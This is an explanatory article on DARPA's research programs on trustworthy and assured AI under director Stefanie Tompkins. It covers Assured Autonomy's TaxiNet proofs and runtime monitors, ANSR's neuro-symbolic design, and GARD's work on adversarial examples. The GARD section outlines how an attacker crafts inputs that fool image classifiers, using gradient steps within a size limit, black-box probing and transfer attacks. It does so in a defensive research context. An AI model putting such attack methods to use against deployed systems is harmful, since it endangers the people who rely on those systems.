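# DARPA's assured-AI research programs under Stefanie Tompkins

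## Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA and how she described its work on trustworthy AI

Stefanie Tompkins is an American geologist and former Army intelligence officer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, from March 2021 to January 2025. During those years DARPA ran several programs on trustworthy artificial intelligence. Researchers in these programs looked for evidence, from proofs, analysis and tests, that an engineer or a commander could use to decide when to rely on an AI system.

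Four programs pursued that evidence most directly. Tompkins inherited Assured Autonomy, on safety evidence for vehicles with machine-learning parts, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), on defending machine learning against deliberate trickery. DARPA announced the other two while she was director. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), announced in June 2022, joins neural networks to explicit logical rules. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), announced in May 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees for generative AI.

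Tompkins had already spent nearly eleven years at DARPA when she became its director on 15 March 2021 (DARPA, 2021). From 2007 she was in turn a program manager, deputy director of one technical office, chief of staff and director of another office. She also served as the agency's acting deputy director before leaving for the Colorado School of Mines in 2018. Brook (2021) writes in *Rapid Research*, a profile for Brown University's alumni magazine, that she wrote her doctoral dissertation on the Moon's crust and served in the Army from 1987 to 1991, leading a platoon in South Korea for part of that time. She left DARPA on 20 January 2025, when the administration changed. Rob McHenry then ran the agency as acting director, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration picks new DARPA director* (2025), until Stephen Winchell was sworn in as her successor that May.

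### How DARPA works

DARPA has no laboratories. Universities, companies and military labs do the research under contract, and DARPA's program managers supply and steer the ideas, as Tompkins explained in Florida in 2023 (Global and National Security Institute, *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins, Director of DARPA, Speaks at USF*). A program manager is an official whom the agency hires for a few years to design and run research programs. Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office under Tompkins, said in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that program managers start by talking to researchers, working out what is possible, and looking for the best return on the money. If the agency approves the resulting plan, it publishes a broad agency announcement, which states the program's goals, tasks and measures and invites proposals. Interested teams can question the program manager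 at a "proposers day" before writing a proposal.

DARPA's director approves programs and defends the portfolio before Congress, but rarely invents a program. Tompkins told Brook that DARPA approves a project "when you've achieved the crispness of the vision" of what it should do for the world. In an *On Point* interview for AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, she said her highest priority was to keep DARPA from becoming a top-down organisation. She also named supply chains as her personal passion, but added that program managers had identified the problem before she arrived. So she oversaw the four assurance programs and answered for them, but other people conceived them.

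At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2022, Tompkins said DARPA had just under 200 government employees and about 250 active programs, with some 50 starting each year and about as many ending. She told the senators that some programs will fail, and that if none did, it would mean "we are not trying hard enough" (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture*, 2022). Asked how much of DARPA's technology never reaches users, she recalled that about 23 percent had not transitioned by any of some eight routes. Transition is the agency's word for handing results to an organisation that will use or maintain them. She did not know what share of the rest had directly reached soldiers. Some of it was in other government labs or in procurement programs that had not yet delivered, so DARPA can count a program as a transition long before anyone in the field depends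 on its results.

### Assurance, guarantees and robustness

In a driverless supply truck, for example, a camera films the road, a neural network classifies each image as containing an obstacle or not, and conventional software controls the brakes. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning that it is part of a larger system and its behaviour comes from data. Engineers trained it on many labelled pictures until its answers were mostly right, instead of writing rules for what a fallen tree looks like.

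A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that must hold, or hold with a stated probability, whenever its listed assumptions hold. Suppose the truck travels at *v* metres per second, reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *a* metres per second squared. It then needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

metres to stop. At 30 km/h, with half a second of reaction time and braking of 4 m/s², that comes to about 13 metres. An engineer can therefore guarantee that the truck stops before a stationary obstacle, on the assumption that the network reports the obstacle at least 13 metres away. The braking half of the argument is school physics. All the difficulty sits in the assumption about the network, which no equation of motion supports.

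Tests can support a weaker assumption, such as that the network misses at most one obstacle in a thousand. To claim that with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs roughly 3,000 independent trials with no misses, in conditions like those on the roads the truck will drive on. If the truck moves from forest to desert, the earlier trials no longer support the claim.

Robustness means that the network keeps giving correct answers when its input changes, whether by accident, as with mud on the lens, or because an enemy has hung up a patterned sheet that the network mistakes for open road. Assurance is the evidence that justifies confidence in the truck as a whole. It includes the braking calculation, the test results, the trials with mud and patterned sheets, and perhaps a monitor that halts the truck when the camera picture stops making sense. Engineers can have a fair amount of assurance without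 any guarantee, and even a flawless guarantee is useless in practice if its assumptions fail in ordinary conditions such as dust.

Armed forces have particular reasons to care about trustworthy AI. One is that their data are worse. In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, her written testimony for the April 2022 hearing, Tompkins (2022) told senators that models trained on large commercial datasets fail on military and intelligence problems. The images and sound are often degraded and noisy because the people in them are not cooperating, the media were seized and damaged, or military sensors differ from commercial ones. Opponents will also look for inputs that make the network fail, however rare, so an average error rate is a poor measure of the danger. The stakes are also high. The Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* reports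 that Matt Turek, Fisher's deputy, stressed the need for trustworthy AI in life-or-death recommendations to soldiers.

### AI Next and AI Forward

DARPA grouped much of its AI work under two umbrella efforts. The older, AI Next, dates from September 2018, before Tompkins became director, and DARPA promised it more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs. DARPA divides the history of AI into waves. The first relied on hand-written rules and the second on statistical learning from data. AI Next was meant to bring a third, "contextual adaptation", in which systems reason about the situation they are in. Its aims included robustness, reliability and security, as well as lower consumption of power and data, common-sense reasoning, explanations of a system's answers and, in the 2021 version of the list, the automation of Pentagon business processes. The $2 billion therefore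 covered more than assurance, and in her accounts of the campaign to Congress, Tompkins did not say how much of it went to assurance.

AI Next also used a quick funding route called AI Exploration, which awards up to $1 million for 18 months of feasibility work and issues contracts in about 90 days. By April 2022, DARPA had made 244 such awards, which had led to at least two larger research investments.

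AI Forward, the later effort, focused on trust. Fisher's office ran it and held two workshops in the summer of 2023, with about 200 participants from companies, universities and government. Fisher explained that current AI "struggles with being trustworthy" and that researchers do not always understand why it works when it does. The participants began with some 800 ideas on sticky notes, narrowed them to 35, and wrote these up in three-page papers. Human-AI alignment was among the most popular themes, including ways for an AI system to represent a person's intent formally. Participants also repeatedly raised better evaluation as a basis for meaningful trust. One group of ideas involved adding friction, contrary to the usual preference for smoothness, so that people would think through an AI's output rather than defer to its confident tone. DARPA planned to fund two explorations based on the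 workshops and was on course for three by October 2023.

*Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, DARPA's page on AI Forward, lists three kinds of research that the agency thinks trustworthy systems need. Foundational theory should establish what is possible and define the limits of particular systems. Engineering should produce systems that work as intended outside the lab, and work on human-AI teaming should make them good partners for people of different backgrounds. AIQ, which seeks mathematical guarantees, is closest to foundational theory, although the page does not present it as a product of the workshops.

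The best-known statement of this work's goal is Fisher's. Her office wanted AI systems that people can "trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so", according to DARPA's *How to create AI technology we can trust* (2023). People easily trust unreliable machines, as the workshop participants worried, so their trust does not show that a machine is reliable. Whether that trust is foolish depends on assurance, meaning the evidence behind it. Fisher's background fits this goal, since she had run DARPA programs in both high-assurance computing and machine learning before she led the office, according to SC Magazine's *Trustworthy AI for National Security*. As a standard, however, her statement does not specify how much evidence is enough, or against which opponent.

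### What Tompkins herself said

Tompkins made her most specific public statement on assured AI on 13 April 2021, four weeks into the job, when she appeared before the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. In her written statement, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), she called Assured Autonomy a "representative example" of AI Next. She described its goal as "continual assurance" that a machine with learned parts is safe and does its job correctly, and reported a demonstration in which a small aircraft taxied around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera.

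In her written statement, Tompkins made measured claims about Assured Autonomy. The program aimed at "an acceptable level of safety", and after 18 months of research it was "exhibiting early signs of progress". She also said that formal models and specifications provided assurances about safety, both at design time and while the aircraft was running. She gave no failure rates and did not list the conditions under which those assurances held, which a reader would need to treat them as guarantees. In her spoken remarks that day, she did not mention the program. AI was one item in a list, and her example of DARPA at its best was the agency's early funding for mRNA vaccines. Since she had been director for less than a month, her staff may well have chosen to include Assured Autonomy in the written statement.

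That autumn she talked to Brook about ethics. She wanted ethical questions to become a more regular part of how DARPA develops technology, but she rejected the idea that any technology is inherently evil. Mustard gas, she noted, led to chemotherapy, and the internet led to social media. She argued that what matters is how a technology is used, and that even imaginative scientists cannot foresee every use. She repeated this argument several times in the following years.

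In April 2022, a year after her first testimony, Tompkins again listed robustness, reliability and security among AI Next's aims, in nearly the same words, but the emphasis had moved. Her "representative example" was now SIGMA+, a network of sensors for detecting chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, which had cut nuisance alarms by 75 percent in a three-month pilot with the Indianapolis police. Her other example was a program for training image recognition on far fewer labelled pictures. Researchers had reached a thousandfold reduction with a 10 percent loss in accuracy, and the eventual target was a millionfold. Both examples have some connection with reliability, since false alarms erode users' trust and scarce data is one cause of brittle models, but neither involves proofs, specifications or attackers trying to fool the model. At that hearing she spoke of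 strong guarantees only for ordinary computing, when she asked the senators to imagine electronics and software "completely secure by design and thus unhackable".

By September 2023, Tompkins was speaking publicly about autonomous systems mainly in terms of ethics. In a keynote at a conference in Tampa on the future and ethics of uncrewed warfare, she presented DARPA's work on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). She said the agency had begun to consider these implications throughout the life of a program, a practice it called "DevEthOps", after DevOps, the software term for joining development with operations. She argued that this sped programs up and brought them closer to what a commander intends, though the institute's published account gives no example of this. When someone asked where the human should end and the machine begin, Tompkins answered that DARPA explores the implications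 of success so that policymakers have the information to decide.

On the same visit, Tompkins made a clear case for independent measurement of quantum computers. She said the field had plenty of excitement but lacked benchmarks that would show objectively whether a machine people can really build would solve a useful problem. DARPA was developing those benchmarks. Almost the same argument applies to AI, and DARPA took up something like it in AIQ eight months later.

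The AFCEA interview appears to date from the last weeks of 2023, since it mentions President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, and refers to DARPA's 2022 regional conferences as having taken place the year before. Asked which technologies pose the greatest threat, Tompkins replied that the greatest threats arise where uncertainty is greatest. Her example was the misuse of AI, both by hostile states and through its effects on society and the economy. The program she cited in her answer was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI that finds and fixes flaws in critical software. That contest uses AI to make other software safer, whereas GARD and AIQ address the reliability of the AI itself.

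Tompkins spoke about AI more often in 2024. On 21 March, she discussed its effect on society and the future of military technology in an interview at a Washington summit, which The Washington Post released as *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju on the future* (2024). Five days later, Mitchell (2024) reported in *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China* that she considered the competition "never as simple as ahead or behind". She acknowledged that China's government holds vast data on its citizens, but counted the division of roles between government and private companies as an American strength.

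Her fullest remarks on generative AI, which produces text or images, followed in July, two months after DARPA announced AIQ. DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) reports that she considered the technology's unintended consequences still too uncertain to speculate about. She compared it with ARPANET, the DARPA network from which the internet grew. People at the time foresaw a remarkable amount, she said, including, she thought, online games, but never social media. She concluded that DARPA should ask how a program's success would affect a complex world and should give policymakers information early, because without it they tend to either accept a technology whole or ban it.

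That caution is consistent with a program that seeks mathematical guarantees. A guarantee covers how a specified system behaves under listed assumptions, while Tompkins was talking about what millions of people will do with such systems, which no specification captures. Still, after April 2021 she spoke publicly a good deal about ELSI, which deals with the consequences of a technology that works, and little about whether the technology works, which the assurance programs study.

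Tompkins is not known to have publicly discussed GARD, ANSR or AIQ by name, though she may have mentioned them in passing in her 2024 interviews with the Washington Post and with Defense One (2024), which circulate as recordings. She has made no known public statement on the subject since leaving government. Colorado School of Mines appointed her provost from May 2025. Its announcement, *Dr. Tompkins most recently served as 23rd director of U.S. Defense Advanced* (2025), highlighted one initiative from her time as director, DARPAConnect, an outreach effort for businesses and universities new to defence work.

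The people who ran the individual programs made the public case for them, sometimes much more boldly than Tompkins did. Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who launched GARD before Tompkins took office, said machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived", according to The Sociable. Tompkins never promised anything so absolute. In her one detailed account of an assurance program, her 2021 testimony on Assured Autonomy, she spoke of acceptable safety and early progress.

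## Assured Autonomy and ANSR: safety evidence for machines that learn

Assured Autonomy started around mid-2018, nearly three years before Tompkins became director. Its program manager, Sandeep Neema, wanted safety evidence for vehicles with learning-enabled components. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the research teams' work on three kinds of vehicle. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. worked with Boeing on an aircraft. HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on an off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle.

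The need for a new kind of evidence for such vehicles is clearest in aviation. According to Collins Aerospace, civil certification assumes that developers can completely specify and verify a system's behaviour before it operates, and military buyers refer to the same process. Under DO-178C, the standard for flight software, developers must show that their code meets its requirements and does nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then look for code that the tests never exercised, which might contain unintended functions. This check reveals very little about a neural network, because the network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, nearly all of which runs on every image. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of Collins's work, noted that nothing in that code can be traced to a requirement.

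The program's researchers therefore tried to prove, before a vehicle moved, that it could not reach a dangerous state. They also tried to monitor the network while it ran and to combine the results in a written argument that engineers could revise while the vehicle was in service.

### Proof before the aircraft moves

Much of the published work concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the ground ahead. From each image a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, *p*, and the angle between its nose and the runway, *θ*. A hand-written rule then sets the steering angle:

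*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

With angles in degrees, an aircraft that is 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that an aircraft taxiing this way at 5 m/s never leaves the runway. In each time step Δ*t*, *p* changes by *v*Δ*t* sin *θ* and *θ* changes by (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*, where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. They divide all combinations of *p* and *θ* into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles the network could produce, and the equations of motion then give every cell the aircraft might occupy one step later. Cells off the runway count as unsafe, and so does any cell from which the aircraft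 might reach an unsafe one. The remaining cells are provably safe. Because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go, some cells it marks unsafe may in fact be safe.

The tool needs a description of the pictures the camera could take from each cell, but nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that looks like a runway. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway pictures. They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its inputs are *p*, *θ* and two numbers that represent other variations, such as how visible the centreline dashes are. Joining this generator to the controller produced a network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing tools to handle. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few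 seconds.

The proof depends heavily on that last condition, and all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues proposed measuring what the generator misses by finding how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. The proof also concerns a simplified network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a TaxiNet of 24 layers, while *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that the earlier proof relied on a smaller controller. The latter paper also extends the analysis to continuous time to cover the moments between steps. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several steps together, which makes each calculation larger.

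### Monitors and assurance cases

Collins's engineers did not expect to prove enough about the network itself, so they surrounded it with software meant to keep any unexpected behavior from endangering the aircraft. In the design Cofer presented, three monitors estimate the aircraft's position independently, using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. A fourth checks whether the current camera image resembles the training data. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The engineers generated both this manager and the software that chooses between monitors from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

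Applying the supply truck's braking calculation to an illustrative aircraft shows what such a design can guarantee. Taxiing at 5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s², the aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks for obstacles every half second, an obstacle may come into range just after a check, and the aircraft rolls another 2.5 metres before the next one. The aircraft is guaranteed to stop before a stationary obstacle only if the monitor can detect it at 15 metres or more. At half the speed, the required detection distance falls to about 4.4 metres, so a "slow" command is useful for moments of doubt. If a wet surface halves the braking, the required distance at 5 m/s rises to 27.5 metres, and a monitor with a range of only 15 metres can no longer support the guarantee.

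An assurance case records such conditions in a structured argument. It starts from a broad claim, such as "the aircraft taxis safely", and divides it into narrower claims until each rests on a proof, a test or a monitor. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), one narrower claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. The paper does not cover obstacle avoidance, which is a separate claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which the program funded, develops ways to measure how well the evidence supports claims about a single learned component.

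The program aimed to keep these arguments current. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) defines "continual assurance" as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and evaluate as the system and its surroundings change. *ReSonAte* (2021) applies this idea to risk, estimating it while a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline, avoids rocks and handles failing thrusters. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses the program's pipe-following vehicle as a case study in how to organise safety arguments.

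### The taxi tests

In 2021, Tompkins described to senators a live exercise in which a small aircraft avoided an obstacle and stopped when it lost a clear camera view. That exercise had taken place by January 2020, and the teams had also connected their tools to a flight simulator. DARPA reported these successes without saying how many trials the teams ran or how many failed, so the exercise shows that the safeguards can work on a real aircraft, but not how often they do.

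In simulation, Cofer's team tested the monitors on a network they had deliberately trained badly, using only morning images, and then ran at four in the afternoon. The network behaved unsafely without the monitors, but when they were in place, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) gives the most informative figures. Boeing gave the Berkeley team an early version of TaxiNet without saying which images it had been trained on. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system fails, to run more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each. These varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position, which could be up to 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the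 centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

The researchers then looked for causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. At an intersection about 1,450 metres along the runway, where the markings disappeared, it veered off completely. On clear afternoons its performance swung up and down, and the team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture as the sun moved. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the swings stopped. They also re-ran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and the aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the errors all came from the network and not from the steering rule.

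Retraining helped a good deal, even with no more images than before:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied, randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from difficult stretches of runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version handled the intersection better but did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained an already retrained network with added intersection images, and its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues concluded that a 14 percent failure rate was "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though they noted that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

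These results also show that a correct proof may cover little. Katz and colleagues' guarantee applies to images like those from a single 200-metre stretch. It does not cover an intersection with no visible markings, where TaxiNet failed worst.

### From taxiing to flight

Cofer listed collision avoidance as the next problem, for the program's second phase. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a DARPA-funded collision-avoidance system built largely at Boeing. Its network learned by trial and error over the equivalent of three years of simulated flying. When another aircraft is on a conflicting course, the system plans a detour of 20 waypoints in under 60 milliseconds. An existing autopilot flies the route, so people can inspect the plan beforehand.

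In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. In 2021 the team demonstrated the system live on a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington. The tests assumed a single other aircraft that did not react, and perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate relatively high and said the system also needed an assurance monitor.

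On land, HRL's tools calculated when a network would become unsafe to use, and simulations confirmed the predictions. The team then used a network on the MRZR to separate ground from obstacles in laser scans, with computer-checked proofs of some of the network's properties. The Northrop Grumman team's underwater vehicle inspected seabed equipment with only basic instructions and no map. DARPA published no failure rates for either demonstration, and Neema said important work remained before the technology was fit for real use.

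DARPA's 2022 announcement of the successor program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, gives the fullest official account of what Assured Autonomy produced. It lists verification tools based on proof and simulation, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* adds that the program released a toolbox to researchers online and planned to offer it through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. These tools help gather evidence, but they do not by themselves show that a particular vehicle is safe enough to field.

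### Proofs about a model, vehicles in the world

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers a written specification and a mathematical model of the world, while a vehicle operates in the real world. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, measured the difference at the University of Pennsylvania. They trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car down a hallway and around a corner using lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. They verified that, in their model, the car never came within 30 centimetres of a wall during a seven-second run. The proofs could handle about 40 beams, while a full scan uses 1,081.

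When the researchers tested verified controllers on the real car, it drove safely in roughly 90 percent of runs with all the hallway's reflective surfaces covered. It crashed more often when they were left uncovered. The mathematics was sound, but the model was built on the assumption that each sensor beam returned the correct distance. In the real hallway, beams bounced off shiny surfaces and gave false readings.

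A better model can narrow the gap. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used recordings from the same car to train networks that imitate lidar errors. For three of four controllers, the simulated crash figures were fairly close to the real ones. For the fourth, the simulations gave figures between 27 and 32, although the real data showed no crashes. The simulations overstated the risk in this case, but there is no guarantee that errors in future models will be in the same direction.

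The program's other approach is to check the proof's assumptions while the vehicle runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) attaches monitors to those assumptions and combines their confidence into an estimate of whether the proof still applies. In one test, an underwater vehicle follows a pipe, and one assumption is that its distance and angle to the pipe stay within the range where verification succeeded. A monitor tracks many possible positions and updates them with each measurement. The test used a detailed simulation in place of a real vehicle, so the result does not show how well the monitors would work at sea.

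This is a good reply to the objection, because engineers no longer have to foresee every shadow or reflection as long as the vehicle detects that something is wrong. But a monitor can only detect problems that its sensors and models cover. If fog obscures the camera's view and an enemy jams the GPS, several monitors may fail together. Cofer himself asked whether engineers could always build monitors and backup controllers that were simpler to verify than the network. The backup must also be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state, and an aircraft in flight cannot halt as it can while taxiing.

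A cautious monitor also interrupts the vehicle unnecessarily. One that checks twice a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks does so about every eight minutes. In the ANSR announcement, DARPA acknowledged that frequently switching to a backup keeps the vehicle safe but compromises its mission. It added that engineers could repair a faulty network only by retraining it, with no guarantee that the fault would go away, much as Fremont and colleagues had found with TaxiNet. Through ANSR, DARPA tried to build learned systems that would need the backup less often.

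### ANSR: adding rules to learned systems

DARPA announced ANSR in June 2022, again under Neema. The announcement describes weaknesses in both established ways of building intelligent machines. Neural networks learn well from data, but it is hard to see how they reach their answers, and they often fail in unfamiliar conditions or when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Engineers can inspect systems built on hand-written rules and prove how they will behave, but these systems cope badly with noisy sensors and with situations their designers did not foresee. The announcement cites Cyc, a long-running effort to write down common-sense knowledge, whose tens of millions of rules are still inadequate for many practical tasks.

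Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic rules. Under ANSR, a trustworthy system must be robust to natural and hostile changes, have an assurance framework that weighs different kinds of evidence about safety and risk, and be predictable with respect to a specification. The rules should help most with predictability, because engineers can compare a rule directly with a specification.

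The announcement sketches one way to train such a system, without requiring teams to follow it. Take, as an illustration, a drone learning to fly between buildings:

1. The neural network adjusts itself to recorded flights, as in ordinary machine learning.
2. A search program looks for a combination of ready-made parts, such as equations of motion and rules about distance from walls, that reproduces the data.
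3. The training process scores the rules and the network together and uses the result to adjust both.
4. The cycle repeats until the rules stop changing.

In flight, the drone would again alternate between the network and the rules until it found an action consistent with both. Engineers could verify the rules before take-off, which they cannot easily do with millions of numerical weights. DARPA cited two early results as grounds for optimism. Anderson and colleagues (2020) had trained a system whose learned behaviour took the form of a small, checkable program, and it did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. Gothoskar and colleagues (2021) had used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were, in several cases raising accuracy 30 to 40 percent above the baseline.

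ANSR has four technical areas. The first covers the hybrid algorithms. The second covers assurance methods, including mapping the conditions under which a system provably meets its specification and estimating the risk under all other conditions. The third provides the test vehicles and missions. In the fourth, an independent team challenges the other teams' safety claims.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the ANSR teams in September 2023. By then, Alvaro Velasquez was program manager. SRI International, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace took on both algorithms and assurance, while the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida, Monash and Carnegie Mellon worked on algorithms. The company Systems & Technology Research builds the demonstrations, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tests the results.

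SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes TrinityNS, one of the funded designs, for which SRI has $5.4 million. It combines foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, with generative AI that handles several kinds of input and with logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. For example, a network can identify a truck and a closed road in a camera image, and a logic program can then derive which routes remain open. If the network misidentifies the truck as a shed, the program will give the wrong answer even if its logic is correct.

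The program's test mission is surveillance of a crowded city. A soldier chooses an area, and an autonomous system explores it and builds a shared picture of who and what is there, including friendly, hostile and neutral people and safe routes. In the announcement, the system also carries a payload for "effects", a military term that includes weapons, and a human supervises its use. The first phase, planned for 18 months, tests separate skills in simulation. In one test the system must manoeuvre safely while the simulator supplies perfect perception, and in another it must recognise activities while a human guides its movement. The second phase combines these skills, and the third moves to live exercises at military sites. Each of these two phases is planned for 15 months, and the third would end in January 2027 on the announcement's planning dates.

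The announcement sets a target of a tenfold improvement over existing systems, the best of which DARPA expected to recognise objects with about 60 percent accuracy. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60 percent, so for this task the target makes sense only as a cut in errors, from 40 percent to 4 percent. When testers change the scene, for instance by altering how people and vehicles move, performance should fall by less than 5 percent.

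These measures reward robustness in tests, which is easier to show than a guarantee for the whole mission. Engineers can write a precise rule for keeping a drone away from walls, and perhaps prove that the drone follows it. They have no comparable rule for telling a fighter from a bystander, so the evidence for that part of the mission will have to come mainly from trials. The general case for neuro-symbolic AI also needed evidence when this work began. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, which appears to describe its part of ANSR, says that the expected gains in safety and ease of verification "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

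## GARD: defending machine learning against deception

GARD, the older program, concentrated entirely on resistance to hostile inputs, which is one of several properties that ANSR's teams aim for. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduced GARD with the example of an altered stop sign. A human driver still recognises the sign, but the network in a self-driving car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit, and the car accelerates through the junction. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong.

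An attacker who finds a pattern that fools a machine learning model can print as many copies as they like. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD for most of the program, said in the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that the first academic papers on the problem appeared around 2015. By 2017, he said, malware makers had fooled a commercial AI malware detector and attacked the vendor's customers.

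### The attacker's problem

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the network. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that gives the largest loss without exceeding a size limit *ε*:

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The way we measure the size of *δ* determines which changes the limit allows. If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can alter the whole picture, but so faintly that a person may not notice. A sticker, or patch, changes one region as much as the attacker wants and leaves most of the picture alone. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) argues that a patch is the more realistic model of a physical attack, because someone with stickers or paint controls only part of what the camera sees.

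An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate how each pixel value affects the loss, shift every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trim any changes that exceed the limit, and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker can send the system many inputs and study its outputs, or design the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target.

### What DARPA asked for

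*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's announcement of the program, describes an arms race that attackers were winning. Researchers built each defence against a particular attack, and somebody soon published another attack that got round it. DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for trying them in realistic scenarios. Over three phases totalling 48 months, teams would start with single sensors, move on to several at once, and finish with combinations such as sound and video. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world. GARD was basic research, so it excluded military systems and data.

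The announcement also set numerical targets. Its main score is the share of lost accuracy that a defence wins back:

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

Here *N* is accuracy with no attack, *P* is accuracy under attack with no defence, and *M* is accuracy under attack with the new defence. For images, the target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last. A second score divides the new defence's gain by the gain from an existing baseline defence. Its final target was 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so a hundredfold improvement is possible only where the baseline recovers about 1 percent of the loss or less. The target of 100 therefore reflects DARPA's low expectations of existing defences for sound and video.

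Siegelmann, GARD's first program manager, left DARPA unexpectedly, and Draper, a computer-vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before the research began. By his count, the program had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Siegelmann had wanted machine learning that could not be deceived, but Draper set a more modest goal. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not expect any one defence to be "perfect forever" and hoped that users could install better defences as they appeared.

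### Training on attacked inputs

The best-known defence, adversarial training, predates GARD. At each step of training, a program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. DARPA considered this promising because it does not depend on which algorithm the attacker uses, as long as the change stays within the chosen limit. But it is slow, and it protects only against changes measured in the way the designers chose. A network trained on faint changes to whole images may still mislabel an image that contains a sticker.

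Adversarial training also gives no guarantee, because the attack used in training may miss the most damaging change to an input. Chiang and colleagues cite a stronger search that found 47 percent more adversarial examples than the usual gradient method.

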